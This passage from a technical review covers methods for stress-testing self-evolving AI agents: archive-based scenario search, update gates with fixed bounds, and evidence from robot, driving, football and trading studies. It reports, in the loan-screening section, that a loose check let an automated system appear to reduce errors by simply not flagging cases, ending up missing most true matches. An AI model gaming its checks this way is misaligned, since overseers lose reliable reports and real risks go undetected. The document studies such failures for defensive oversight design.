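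The fresh search can build on earlier ones. In *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) tested ways of reusing earlier searches on a series of related systems. In one experiment, the search moved a pedestrian to cause a collision with a simulated car whose blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. In another, the cars had blind spots in different directions. Two others used agents on a grid.

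Continuing from the previous search and adjusting it gave a head start but ended up worse than a search from scratch in three of the four experiments. A more elaborate method combined all earlier searches with a new one and learned how much to rely on each. It cut the number of training steps by about half for some of the improving grid agents and by more than 90 percent for some versions of the improving car. But when the systems failed in very different ways, the basic form of this method could take longer than a search from scratch, and Corso and Kochenderfer had to let it transform the old solutions before reusing them.

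Their searches looked for the most likely failure and didn't build an archive. Still, the results are a good reason to include random scenarios in step 3, because a search that starts only from old failures may use its whole budget near weaknesses that the update has already removed.

### Tests that evolve with the system

The idea of developing tests together with the system is older than the current agents. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) call it scenario coevolution in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, which concerns industrial software that keeps learning after delivery. They argue that fixed tests would leave such software tuned to whatever the tests contained, so they propose an arms race in which the system trains on its hardest cases and the test generator has to find harder ones.

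In their notation, a scenario records the situation, the system's behaviour, whether the system met its goal, and a score. One scenario is at least as hard as another if it requires the system to meet its goal whenever the other does, and requires at least as high a score. A new collection of scenarios is at least as hard as the old one if, for every scenario in the old collection, the new one contains a scenario that is at least as hard. As the system improves, each collection must be at least as hard as the one before.

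This definition has a gap because it compares demands but not situations. A single scenario with the highest possible demand would count as at least as hard as a collection of hundreds, even if it tested only a fall in bond prices. Gabor and colleagues separately advise keeping valid old scenarios and rechecking them, which avoids the problem in practice. With an archive divided into cells, the definition could include this advice by requiring that the tests become no easier in any cell.

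They add two precautions. The first is that the final tests should share as little data as possible with the scenarios used during development. Sygkounas and colleagues, who evolve environments and control programs together, followed a similar principle when they tested their programs on standard mazes and a simulated town that they had not used during evolution. The second is to allow progressively less change, with less after delivery than in the laboratory and less in operation than during installation. If the system seems to need a drastic change, a person should review it first.

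This is a formal proposal with no experiments, so it can't show how fast the tests must evolve or what they would cost.

### What do existing gates test?

Steward, an investing system described in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026), separates fixed and changeable parts most strictly. Nine language-model agents read news and company filings, choose American shares and funds, and review the results. Ordinary code enforces the limits by rejecting any purchase that would make cash negative, put more than 20 percent of the portfolio in one position or more than 40 percent in one sector, or raise total exposure above 90 percent. After a loss of 3 percent in a day, the code sells everything.

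The system can't edit this code or the instructions of the two agents that enforce discipline. Once a quarter, another agent reviews the record and proposes adding or deleting up to three short passages in the remaining agents' instructions. The proposal form has a field for the agent concerned, which doesn't accept the names of the two protected agents. The reviewing agent therefore can't propose weakening them, which is safer than instructing it not to.

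Steward's gate applies twelve rules about form, including rules on an addition's length, its similarity to existing text, and forbidden words such as "never" and "override". The rules also require every cycle of edits to be reversible in one step. They don't measure how an addition affects the agent's decisions, so Feng and colleagues replay recorded inputs with and without the addition and compare the outputs.

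The system traded in a simulated account at live prices for 102 days in 2026, and its two quarterly reviews show how these checks differ. In the first review, the gate rejected a proposal about heeding economic warnings because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. Replay then suggested that the proposal would have changed almost nothing, because the differences were no larger than those between two runs of the unchanged agent.

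In the second experiment, the gate accepted an addition that told an agent to act on repeatedly missed opportunities. The agent followed the prescribed form in 5 of the 20 replays where it applied and in none of the 8 where it did not. But it named no more of the missed opportunities than before (25 of 64, compared with 26), because its input lacked the count it needed to recognise them. The form of the addition was fine, and the flaw appeared only in replay. Each experiment cost less than $20.

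Feng and colleagues also tested the fixed rules on prices from 2015 to 2026. With 50 sets of randomly chosen shares, the rules reduced the largest fall in the portfolio's value every time, and the median went from 37 to 28 percent. With shares chosen for their recent gains, the figure went from 61 to 33 percent. The portfolio could still lose a third of its value because code that blocks every oversized purchase can't guarantee a minimum value for what the company already owns. An invariant such as "capital is at least 8" therefore also needs to be tested with the scenarios.

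#### A gate that tests past cases

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, measured a gate that tests behaviour. The simulated system screens businesses that apply for loans. Each alert concerns a possible match between an owner of the business and, say, a sanctions list or a negative news report, and the system flags or clears it. At first, the rule is to flag relevant matches if the owner's stake is at least 25 percent. The regulator then reinterprets this rule. The threshold may rise, some kinds of match may stop counting, or the threshold may apply to the owner's effective stake through a chain of companies. For example, someone who owns half of a firm that owns 40 percent of the applicant has an effective stake of 20 percent.

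All three reinterpretations make the old system flag too many people. A program proposes changes to the harness, and the gate admits a change only if, on past cases, it reduces the kind of error that prompted it by a statistically significant amount and introduces errors in at most 0.5 percent of the cases that the current version gets right.

One rejected proposal, to have the system ignore matches with official sanctions lists, shows why both conditions matter. Among 4,561 past cases that the system should have cleared, the change would have removed 287 wrong flags and added 4, a clear improvement. But it would also have made the system wrong on 864 of the 6,696 cases (12.9 percent) it had previously got right, mostly by clearing sanctioned owners.

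Akhtyamov compared this gate with a looser check, which admits any change that reduces visible errors in recent cases, and with the same gate using answers from before the reinterpretation. Each arrangement had 90 runs.

| Check | Changes proposed | Admitted | Harmful changes admitted | Runs that ended with over 10% of true matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, answers under the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
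| Fewer visible recent errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
| Gate, answers under the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The looser check fails because analysts review every flagged alert but only 5 percent of the cleared ones, so a system that stops flagging seems to stop making mistakes. In one setting, the system ended up missing an average of 79.7 percent of the matches it should have flagged.

The zero in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov counted harmful changes on past cases very similar to those the gate used, so a change that passed on one set was likely to pass on the other. The experiment also used synthetic data and no language model. The library of possible repairs always contained the right one, so the experiment tests whether the gate can choose well between known options.

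Its tolerance of 0.5 percent also wouldn't suit an invariant, because it would allow one new breach per update in a treasury archive of 240 scenarios. Akhtyamov needed some tolerance because random errors affect 2 percent of the simulated decisions. Even with 0.5 percent, the gate blocked the correct repair in half of the ten runs with the most extreme change to ownership chains, while a tolerance of 1 percent let it through in all ten. A treasury gate could allow some tolerance for ordinary mistakes and none for a broken bound.

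A better gate helps more when updates do damage more often. In *SAGE* (2026), a simple gate had regression rates of 36.5 percent on mathematics tasks and 42.8 percent on office-document tasks. A statistical gate removed these regressions and raised the final scores from 34.15 to 48.78 in mathematics and from 32.93 to 45.12 on office documents. The benefit was small on two other sets of tasks, where the simple gate had regression rates below 5 percent.

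#### Do agents keep what they have learned?

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) presents EvoPathBench, which tracks one ability of a trading agent while the agent keeps learning. The language model stays fixed, and only the agent's memory or written skills change. The benchmark has 1,800 sequences of five short trading tasks, based on cryptocurrency prices and on simulated markets with similar properties. To test retention, the researchers have the agent practise for two tasks in one kind of market, such as one with lasting trends, and then learn from three unrelated markets. They test frozen copies of the agent on an unseen task of the original kind before and after the unrelated learning.

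Average results can hide large losses. With a method called SkillOpt, performance fell in 20.8 percent of cases, compared with 23.6 percent for an agent that learned nothing and varied only by chance. But when performance fell, the average loss was 5.6 points with SkillOpt and 3.1 with the other agent. In the worst tenth of cases, the average losses were 12.7 and 7.5 points, respectively. A gate based only on the average margin over an archive would miss this pattern, which is another reason to use the smallest margin.

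Lin and colleagues also compared an agent that accepted updates freely with one that required an improvement on practice tasks and limited any regressions. The safeguards halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, mainly because the agent accepted far fewer updates. But the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5 percent, and practice tasks predicted performance on unseen tasks no better with the safeguards than without them, with about 56 percent agreement in both cases. Missing some improvements in exchange for fewer harmful updates may be reasonable for a treasury agent that already works.

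### When a new rule conflicts with a fixed bound

Regulatory shocks cause a special problem because they can change what the bounds ought to be. Suppose a regulator raises the legal minimum for free cash to 12. An agent that ends with 9 satisfies the company's own bound of 8 but breaks the law, so the fixed bound is now too weak.

The committee can prevent this by referring to the law in the invariant: every day, free cash must be at least 8 or the legal minimum in force, whichever is higher. The wording stays fixed, and the scenario sets the legal minimum. If the regulator later lowers its minimum to 6, the company's own 8 still applies. This works only for kinds of rule that the committee foresaw when it wrote the invariant.

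Old tests can also block a necessary change. In the last row of the table above, the gate still used answers from before the reinterpretation. It rejected everything, including the exactly correct repair 470 times, because obeying the new rule counted as a mistake under the old one. Akhtyamov's remedy is to have the compliance department write the new rule as a short program and apply it to all the stored cases. The system then looks for a repair by itself, but people decide what counts as correct, so if they write the rule wrongly, the system will adapt to the mistake.

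In a similar case in EvoPathBench, after a change in how the market behaved, one proposed update gained 12.1 points on the new task and lost an average of 2.9 on three earlier ones. Another gained 5.3 on the earlier tasks, lost 8.9 on the new one and had the best overall average. The gate accepted an update only if fewer than a quarter of the tasks got worse. Each update did worse on at least one of the four tasks, which is already a quarter, so the gate rejected both and kept the old behaviour.

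Relying on the agent to discover a new rule from experience would be risky. Lin and colleagues gave agents three tasks under one market relationship, then two under the opposite relationship. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the methods adapted significantly better than an agent that learned nothing. One method improved after the first contrary example but lost most of the gain after the second. A legal change should therefore reach the treasury agent as an explicit instruction, with its effective date, before the agent can break the new rule.

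The hardest case is a rule that makes a bound impossible to meet. Suppose a new law requires the company to keep at least 12 with a single clearing bank. A deposit is a claim on the bank, so the law conflicts with the limit of 10 on any claim. The search will find this shock quickly, because every agent fails it, and will then make it worse by raising the required deposit. The gate will reject every update, including useful ones, and keep the old version, which also fails.

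The gate therefore needs a third verdict, "conflict", besides pass and fail. The treasury bounds are linear inequalities, so a standard optimisation program can check whether any division of the company's money satisfies all of them. Timing conflicts are harder to detect, such as a deposit of 30 due tomorrow when the company has 20 in cash and bond sales take two days. The reference solutions described earlier would help with those cases. When the gate returns "conflict", the agent should make no new commitments and hand the decision to people.

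Neither the agent nor the developers who want their update approved should have the authority to change the bound, since it exists to limit the agent. In the treasury company, that decision belongs to the risk committee. Gabor and colleagues treat any change in the system's goals as the start of a new sequence of tests. This suggests giving each set of bounds a version number and a date, and rerunning the archive whenever the bounds change.

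People also change the gate's rules. Between Steward's two reviews, the length limit for proposals rose from 200 to 300 characters, so the gate would no longer have rejected the 282-character proposal for its length. That change was harmless, but it shows why the record should include changes to the gate as well as to the agent.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with obligations that apply from December 2027. Akhtyamov explains that a provider can describe in advance how such a system may change as it learns. Changes within that description don't count as a substantial modification, but unforeseen changes that affect compliance do. A fixed gate and a fixed list of permitted edits could form part of the description, but a bound that nobody foresaw would be much harder to include. American bank regulators issued new guidance on models in April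 2026 but excluded agentic AI, so American banks have no official template to follow. No regulator has reviewed Akhtyamov's design.

Even an authorised change to a bound can hide a deterioration in the agent. If the committee lowered the minimum for free cash from 8 to 5, version 2's margin in the archived scenario would rise from −0.375 to zero, although the agent would be no safer. The committee should therefore see the results of the current and proposed versions of the agent under both the old and new bounds before it decides.

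## What has this kind of testing found so far?

Most of the evidence about what quality-diversity searches find comes from tests on robots, simulated cars and a program that plays football. In finance, researchers have mostly used these searches to improve trading strategies, and have written the shocks by hand.

### A robot that shares a table with a person

Bhatt and colleagues tested their package-labelling robot in 2023. Three boxes stand on an L-shaped table, and each needs a label from the person and a stamp from the robot. The two can't work on the same box at once. The robot tracks the person's hand, estimates which box the person is heading for, and aims for the nearest other box that it still has to stamp. A scenario is six numbers that give the positions of the boxes. The objective is the time the pair takes to finish, up to 100 seconds.

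Each search ran 10,000 simulations. One archive sorted scenarios by the smallest distance between boxes and the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong guess. Another sorted them by the length of the robot's path and the time spent waiting. The table gives the average QD-scores.

| Method | Box distance and wrong guesses | Path length and waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 62,377 | 13,856 |
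| MAP-Elites | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| CMA-MAE with a surrogate model | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Gradient search with a surrogate model | 106,875 | 19,262 |

The gradient search uses the slope of the surrogate's predictions to change scenarios. With box distance and wrong guesses as measures, MAP-Elites scored only 9 percent more than random sampling, while the better surrogate version scored 81 percent more. With path length and waiting, CMA-MAE did worse than the older and simpler MAP-Elites. These results are a reason to try more than one algorithm for economic shocks.

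The surrogate was less accurate than you would expect from its scores. Only 2 to 4 percent of its scenarios landed in the exact cell it predicted, and the average miss on this task was 7 to 11 cells. But scenarios spread across the predicted archive were also spread across the real one, which was enough for the surrogate to help.

This advantage disappeared when the search could also vary the person's speed and how directly they moved. CMA-MAE alone scored 120,687, about the same as with a surrogate (120,790) and well above the gradient search (106,573). Bhatt and colleagues suspect that the person's behaviour affected the outcome too strongly for the network to predict it well. A treasury agent could cause the same difficulty, because a small change in a shock may change what it buys and sells.

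When a program had to repair an invalid scenario, such as one with a box off the table, the search subtracted the size of the correction from the objective. Without this penalty, none of the surrogate searches finished, because they exploited errors in the network's predictions at extreme positions until the calculations failed. A treasury search that repairs its scenarios should probably use a similar penalty.

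#### The failures

One delay came from the way the robot combined its guesses about where the person was going. The robot had boxes 1 and 2 left to stamp, and box 2 was closer. Its best choice was box 2 if the person was heading for box 1 or box 3, and box 1 if the person was heading for box 2. For example, if it gave box 2 a probability of 40 percent and the others 30 percent each, box 2 would be the person's most likely destination. The robot would still head there, because the other two possibilities added up to 60 percent. Once the person's goal became clear, the robot had to travel back to box 1.

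Another delay occurred even though the robot made no wrong guess. The person labelled box 1 and then box 2, while the robot stamped box 2 and then box 1. Both then needed box 3, so one had to wait. In a third scenario, the robot assigned 90 percent probability to a wrong guess, but this barely slowed the work. Improving only the robot's guesses would have left some of the delays in place.

Bhatt and colleagues reproduced four scenarios on a real robot arm, with a person copying the simulated movements. The test confirmed that the failures can happen outside the simulator, but it did not measure how often they would. The researchers point out that a study in which people moved freely would need a very large number of participants to observe such rare events.

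The search also found faults in the simulator. The simulated arm could not reach some box positions that the real arm could, because of small errors in the file that described the robot. In a financial simulator, some of the first "failures" found are likely to be simulator errors too.

Finally, the researchers reversed the objective and looked for arrangements that let the pair finish quickly. In the faster of their two examples, which took 31 seconds, the boxes were close together. The robot still assigned a probability of 0.8 to a wrong guess, but it could switch to another box quickly. A treasury search could likewise look for conditions in which the agent copes well, which might suggest how to reduce the cost of its mistakes.

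The robot's decision rule dates from 2016, and the simulated person was simple, so these particular faults are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since applied the same kind of search to traffic and to competing teams of agents.

### Cars in simulated traffic

*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) generated dangerous traffic by altering real recordings. The program takes 15 seconds of recorded traffic, picks one vehicle near the car under test, and changes that vehicle's acceleration and steering at each moment, within fixed limits. The objective is 1 if the altered vehicle hits the car under test and 0 if it hits anything else. If it hits nothing, the objective is exp(−d), where d is the closest distance in metres. Near misses therefore score higher than distant ones, with 0.37 for passing at one metre and 0.05 for passing at three.

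The archive has 4,000 cells, based on the average change in steering, the time of impact and the direction of impact. Huang and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulations and averaged the results over five altered vehicles in each of three situations. The table shows coverage.

| Method | Turn across traffic | Fast lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.0% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
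| CMA-ES, an ordinary optimiser | 18.2% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Best of three learning methods | 27.9% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| CaDRE | 56.5% | 54.1% | 54.2% |

CaDRE, which builds on CMA-ME, covered about twice as many cells as the best alternative, and its scenarios were more dangerous on average than any other method's. In the joystick experiment, by contrast, the optimiser had found fewer but more severe scenarios.

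When progress stalls, CaDRE tends to restart from an elite with empty cells around it. Huang and colleagues tested this restart rule on the lane change. At one setting, the rule raised the QD-score by 8 to 33 percent for three of the five vehicles and lowered it by 2 to 4 percent for the other two. The largest gain was for the vehicle for which dangerous scenarios were hardest to find.

The study is good evidence that the search finds varied scenarios, but weak evidence about self-driving cars. The driver under test only followed its recorded path, braking and swerving if a vehicle came within 5 metres ahead. The simulator ignored lanes and barriers. *Dynasto* counts a crash only if the other car left enough room, but CaDRE's objective rewarded every collision equally, so some of its crashes may have been unavoidable.

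Its method of staying close to reality would suit market shocks. A search could start with the daily prices from a past crisis and change each day's move within limits. This would keep many of the irregularities that are lost when a price path is described by only three numbers. The limits would have to apply to several prices together, or the search could break the relationships between them.

#### A competition scored with an archive

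Researchers can also use an archive to score other testing methods. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023) gave six tools three hours per run to design roads that would make a simulated car leave its lane. The driver was either BeamNG.AI, which has the road's full layout in advance, or Dave-2, a neural network that steers using camera images.

The organisers sorted the failures by four features: the directions the road took, its sharpest bend, how much the steering varied, and how close the car drove to the edge of the lane. They divided each feature into ten intervals, which gave 10,000 cells. A run's score was the number of cells in which it found a failure, divided by the number in which any tool found one in any run. A tool's final score was the sum of its average scores for the two drivers, so the maximum was 2.

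| Tool | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

Even the winning tool's average run reached only about 11 percent of the cells where the tools collectively found failures, so a team that ran one tool once would have missed most of the known variety. BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 kilometres an hour and Dave-2 at up to 25, so their figures don't show which driver was safer.

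CRAG, which builds roads from systematic combinations of lengths and curves, won the six-tool competition described by Biagiola and colleagues. It beat RIGAA, which combines learning with evolution, and WOGAN, which uses generative neural networks. WOGAN produced by far the most roads, but nearly half of them were invalid. Biagiola and colleagues don't describe any of the six tools as searching with an archive, so the results don't indicate how quality-diversity search would have ranked.

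Systematic combination would therefore be a harder baseline for a treasury search to beat than random sampling. The treasury scenario has nine numbers. If each could take three values, there would be 19,683 combinations, but a few dozen scenarios would cover every pair of values. Such a set could well have caught firm B's failure, which required a large fall in bonds and A's collapse at the same time.

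#### A team of testing programs

In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026) divided the tester's work among three programs. One uses a language model to write traffic scenarios with poor visibility, such as fog or darkness. Another runs each scenario with and without the visibility problem and checks whether the problem makes the car behave much worse. The third keeps a coarse archive and selects which scenarios to develop further. All three share results through a common store. The table gives the number of failures per 100 scenarios, from 50 rounds per arrangement.

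| Arrangement | Highway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer alone | 12 | 38 |
| Writer and checker, working separately | 14 | 58 |
| All three, sharing results | 52 | 52 |

Coordination nearly quadrupled the number of failures on the highway but not on the roundabout. If each round tested one scenario, the two higher roundabout figures amount to 26 and 29 failures out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highway difference, 26 failures against 7, is hard to explain by chance.

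The additional failures were of the same kinds as before. Gu and colleagues counted five types, such as collisions and lane departures, and every arrangement triggered between 3.7 and 3.9 of them on average. With so few types, the count could hardly have risen much. The experiment also introduced the archive and the common store at the same time, so we can't tell from it which of them helped. Gu and colleagues describe the study as work in progress, and the driver was again a simple set of rules.

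### A football team that loses to its former self

The objective proposed earlier compares the treasury company's agent with simple reference agents. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a similar comparison to test TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computer system and was the strongest program available for that game.

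A scenario sets the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The search, called MADRID, uses CMA-ME. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each scenario to the cell where the ball starts. It fills these cells separately for each of 51 reference players, which gives 8,160 cells in all. Three are bots that come with the game, and the other 48 reference players are copies of TiZero saved during its training.

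The objective is an estimate of regret, meaning how much better another player would have done in TiZero's place:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores first in a short passage of play, −1 if B does, and 0 if nobody scores. Suppose an old copy of TiZero scores against the current version from a certain position, but neither side scores when the current version plays itself from there. The regret is 1 − 0 = 1. The maximum regret is 2, when the reference player scores and TiZero, in its place, concedes.

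On random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, so an ordinary test would not have shown any of the weaker players doing better than TiZero. MADRID found positions with high regret in every part of the pitch. In about 90 percent of the positions it collected, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero, and in about 70 percent the weaker player scored.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a method that kept an archive but filled it only with new random positions. It did almost as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind because it couldn't build on the positions it had already found. This comparison isolates the value of copying and varying elites better than a comparison with plain random sampling does.

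The researchers watched the worst cases and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot at its own goal. Its players always sprinted, so they often missed easy shots that the reference players made after slowing down. They also struggled to stop slow opponents. In one replay, an attacker walked past three defenders and scored. In another, almost the whole team ran back towards its own goal while the ball was near the opponent's, leaving a single attacker without support.

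The 48 saved copies make the study especially relevant to evolving systems. Whenever an old copy did better than the final version, further training had apparently made the program worse in that situation, although it had improved on average. Samvelyan and colleagues used the copies only as a convenient set of opponents. A treasury gate could use earlier versions of the agent to search directly for shocks that an old version survives and the proposed one doesn't.

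A run of 5,000 rounds took about eight and a half days, and a slower simulator would take longer. The game is partly random, and each score was an average of only four repeats, so luck probably inflated some of the results. The paper doesn't report how often such positions arise in full matches, and it leaves retraining TiZero on them to future work.

Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), includes this work and applies the approach to a different class of systems. Researchers have also used quality-diversity archives to probe language models.

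### Trading strategies in an archive

*Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* deals with large share orders, which brokers spread over minutes or hours because a big order moves the price against the trader. The study began with a neural network that decides how much to trade each minute. On average, the network traded at a price 2.13 hundredths of a percent worse than the price at the start of the order, compared with 5.23 hundredths for a standard schedule based on trading volume.

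MAP-Elites then made small random changes to the network to look for a specialist for each of nine market conditions. It tested 128,000 candidates in 5.5 hours, using American share prices from the first nine months of 2022. The table compares the specialists' costs with those of the original network in the last three months of that year. A plus sign means an improvement.

| | Low liquidity | Medium liquidity | High liquidity |
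|---|---|---|---|
| Low volatility | −3.3% | −1.2% | +2.7% |
| Medium volatility | −13.3% | +8.1% | +9.3% |
| High volatility | −30.2% | +10.3% | −4.4% |

Every specialist had beaten the original network on the data used for the search, but only four did so on new data, where the average result was 2.4 percent worse. The study attributes the largest losses to overfitting in cells with little data. With thousands of candidates for each cell, the search could find a network that happened to suit a small set of orders.

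Luck could mislead a search for economic shocks in the same way, which is another reason to rerun stored scenarios with new seeds.

The study also shows how hard it is to simulate a market's reaction to an agent's own trades. Its model of price impact explained only about 2 to 10 percent of the variation in one-minute price changes, and the researchers dropped the stocks for which it explained less than 2 percent. They consider these low percentages realistic because most short-term price movement is noise. But if the treasury agent had to sell bonds quickly in a crisis, its simulated loss would depend heavily on such a model.

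#### More variety, but no more realism

*Decomposing Financial Market Dynamics via Mechanism Analysis in an Evolutionary Multi-Agent Simulation* tested whether more varied traders make a simulated market more realistic. Each of its 120 traders had 16 settings, such as a tendency to follow the crowd. After every 20 trading days, the program selected traders and bred new ones from them. Each run lasted 50 generations, with 20 random seeds in each of three market conditions.

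Ordinary selection keeps the top 20% of traders by risk-adjusted return. The quality-diversity version keeps the best trader of each type. It raised the variety of strategies by 0.27 to 1.12 bits, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 bits for the four classes of strategy.

To measure realism, the study checked for five statistical features of real markets, such as the tendency of large price moves to follow one another. The quality-diversity version changed the share of these features that appeared by −0.11, −0.08 and +0.03 in the three conditions. None of the changes was statistically significant, even though the search gave traders extra credit if their own profits and losses showed realistic patterns.

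Changing the market itself so that crowds of traders buying or selling together could push prices further worked better. The share of features reproduced rose from 0.51 to 0.64 in random conditions, from 0.20 to 0.40 in conditions modelled on the 2008 crisis, and from 0.26 to 0.46 in a debt-financed boom. The improvement in random conditions was the least certain. Even with this change, the crisis simulation reproduced only two of the five features on average, and one feature never appeared in any condition.

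The crisis result is the most worrying for a stress test. A quality-diversity search would fill its archive just as easily in a simulator that behaves unlike a real crisis, so high coverage would not reveal the problem.

### Hand-written shocks for trading agents

Agents based on language models already trade with real money. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a figure of more than 150,000 accounts for such agents at the American broker Robinhood by September 2026. They examined whether 15 academic designs could foresee a crash, react quickly, limit their losses and recover afterwards. Twelve earned no credit on at least one of these points. None of the papers on these designs describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond.

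Seven of the designs have published code, but none of it enforces a maximum loss or position size outside the language model, unlike Steward, the investing system whose fixed code blocks oversized purchases. The missing limits are less worrying because none of the published programs can place orders. A company would have to add that ability, and could add limits at the same time.

Two experts assigned the ratings, which depend partly on judgement. When Wang and Saxena had language models repeat the exercise, the results differed on 53 percent of the individual ratings. Ratings based on the code agreed with those based on the papers in 39 of 63 cases.

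The simulation gives firmer evidence. Wang and Saxena recorded how three current language models trade a single position, then put hundreds of agents that decide the same way into a simulated market. The hand-written shock was a fall in prices about as large as the "flash crash" of 2010, when American shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars. The price fell by 9.2 percent without the agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall. The extra fall disappeared when the researchers added an automatic halt and strict loss limits that didn't depend on the language model.

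The treasury simulation leaves out this feedback because its bond prices follow a path fixed in advance. Suppose many other companies used the same agent, and their sales deepened the 10 percent fall in bonds to 18.8 percent, the same proportion as in Wang and Saxena's market. The treasury company would lose 11.3 on its bonds instead of 6. Firm B would fail as well as Firm A, and the company's capital would end at about 3.4 instead of 10, below the bound of 8. This is only an illustration, since the proportion comes from one simulation of shares, but it shows that a shock can start within the committee's chosen range of severity and then exceed it because of how agents respond. The committee would have to decide whether that range applies to the initial shock or to the resulting fall.

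The same agent could also pass every scenario alone but fail when many similar agents are in the market. A search could test this by making their number a setting of the scenario or one of its measures.

### How far does this reach for economic shocks?

Researchers have shown that trading agents can deepen a market crash that someone else designed. Using the loan-screening system described earlier, they have also shown that a reinterpreted rule can make an automated system's decisions wrong, and that a bad check can then make them worse. The evidence on counterparty failures comes mainly from networks of simulated banks in which no language-model agent makes decisions.

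Each of these experiments concentrates on one kind of shock, so none would reveal a failure like B's. None used quality-diversity search to generate shocks, so they can't show whether an archive would find more failures than an expert, a random sample or a systematic set of combinations. The large gains in coverage for robots and cars are a reason to try the method in finance, but they don't predict how large the gain would be there.

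Checking the results will also be harder. Bhatt and colleagues could place three boxes on a table and watch the real arm repeat its mistake, but nobody can stage a market crash, a bankruptcy and a new law in the same fortnight to see whether a treasury agent really runs out of cash. Engineers could replay past crises, which contain few such combinations, or run the scenario in a second simulator built by other people. If the failure appeared in only one simulator, they would still have to find out which simulator was wrong.

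## What does a run with no violations show?

Engineers can replay a failure in a second simulator, but a run with no violations gives them no specific scenario to replay. Suppose version 4 of the treasury agent fixes the fault involving short notice periods. It passes every scenario in the archive, and a new search of 10,000 simulations finds no scenario in the committee's range that breaks a bound. The developers might then claim that they found no violations, that violations are rare, or that violations are impossible.

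Testers who find no violations need only a record of what they tried to support that statement. They can call violations rare only if they also know how likely each kind of scenario is and their runs reflect those probabilities. They can call violations impossible only if they have an argument that covers every scenario in the range, including those nobody ran. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) similarly treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks, and leaves proof to a different field.

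### Three thousand clean draws

Let p be the unknown probability that a randomly drawn scenario breaks a bound. One scenario passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent scenarios all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

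p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3,000 draws with no violations give a 95 percent upper bound of 0.1 percent on the violation rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 batches of 3,000 draws would have no violations.

A failure rate of 0.1 percent can still be too high. If each draw represents an ordinary period of 20 trading days, the company goes through about 126 such periods in ten years. At that rate, it would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one breach over the ten years.

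Showing that an event is very rare takes far more evidence. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes a calculation by the research organisation RAND. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test drives alone could not provide enough evidence before release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Simulated runs are much cheaper, but they support a claim about the simulator, and someone still has to show that the simulator resembles the real world.

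The draws must also be independent. Three thousand 20-day windows cut from ten years of prices are not, because neighbouring windows share most of their days. Only about 126 of them don't overlap, and even if those were independent, the bound would be 2.4 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated, a record with some failures can eventually support near-certainty about a bound. This is probably because the spacing of the failures shows whether they cluster, which a record without failures can't show.

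When the system is updated, runs of the old version may no longer count as evidence about the new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says reusing them is probably infeasible for machine-learned software, because nobody can explain the model well enough to say what an update left unchanged. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods for carrying evidence over, for example by assuming that the update is an improvement. The treasury agent's gate is supposed to check that assumption, so it would be safer to draw 3,000 new scenarios.

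### Why searched scenarios don't count as draws

The 10,000 simulations in the fresh search do not give a bound of 3/10,000, because the search chose its scenarios based on earlier results, so they are neither independent nor representative. A search for violations that finds none may well be stronger evidence than the same number of random draws, although the rule of three can't measure how much stronger. But the search may have run most of its simulations in a region where the agent is safe.

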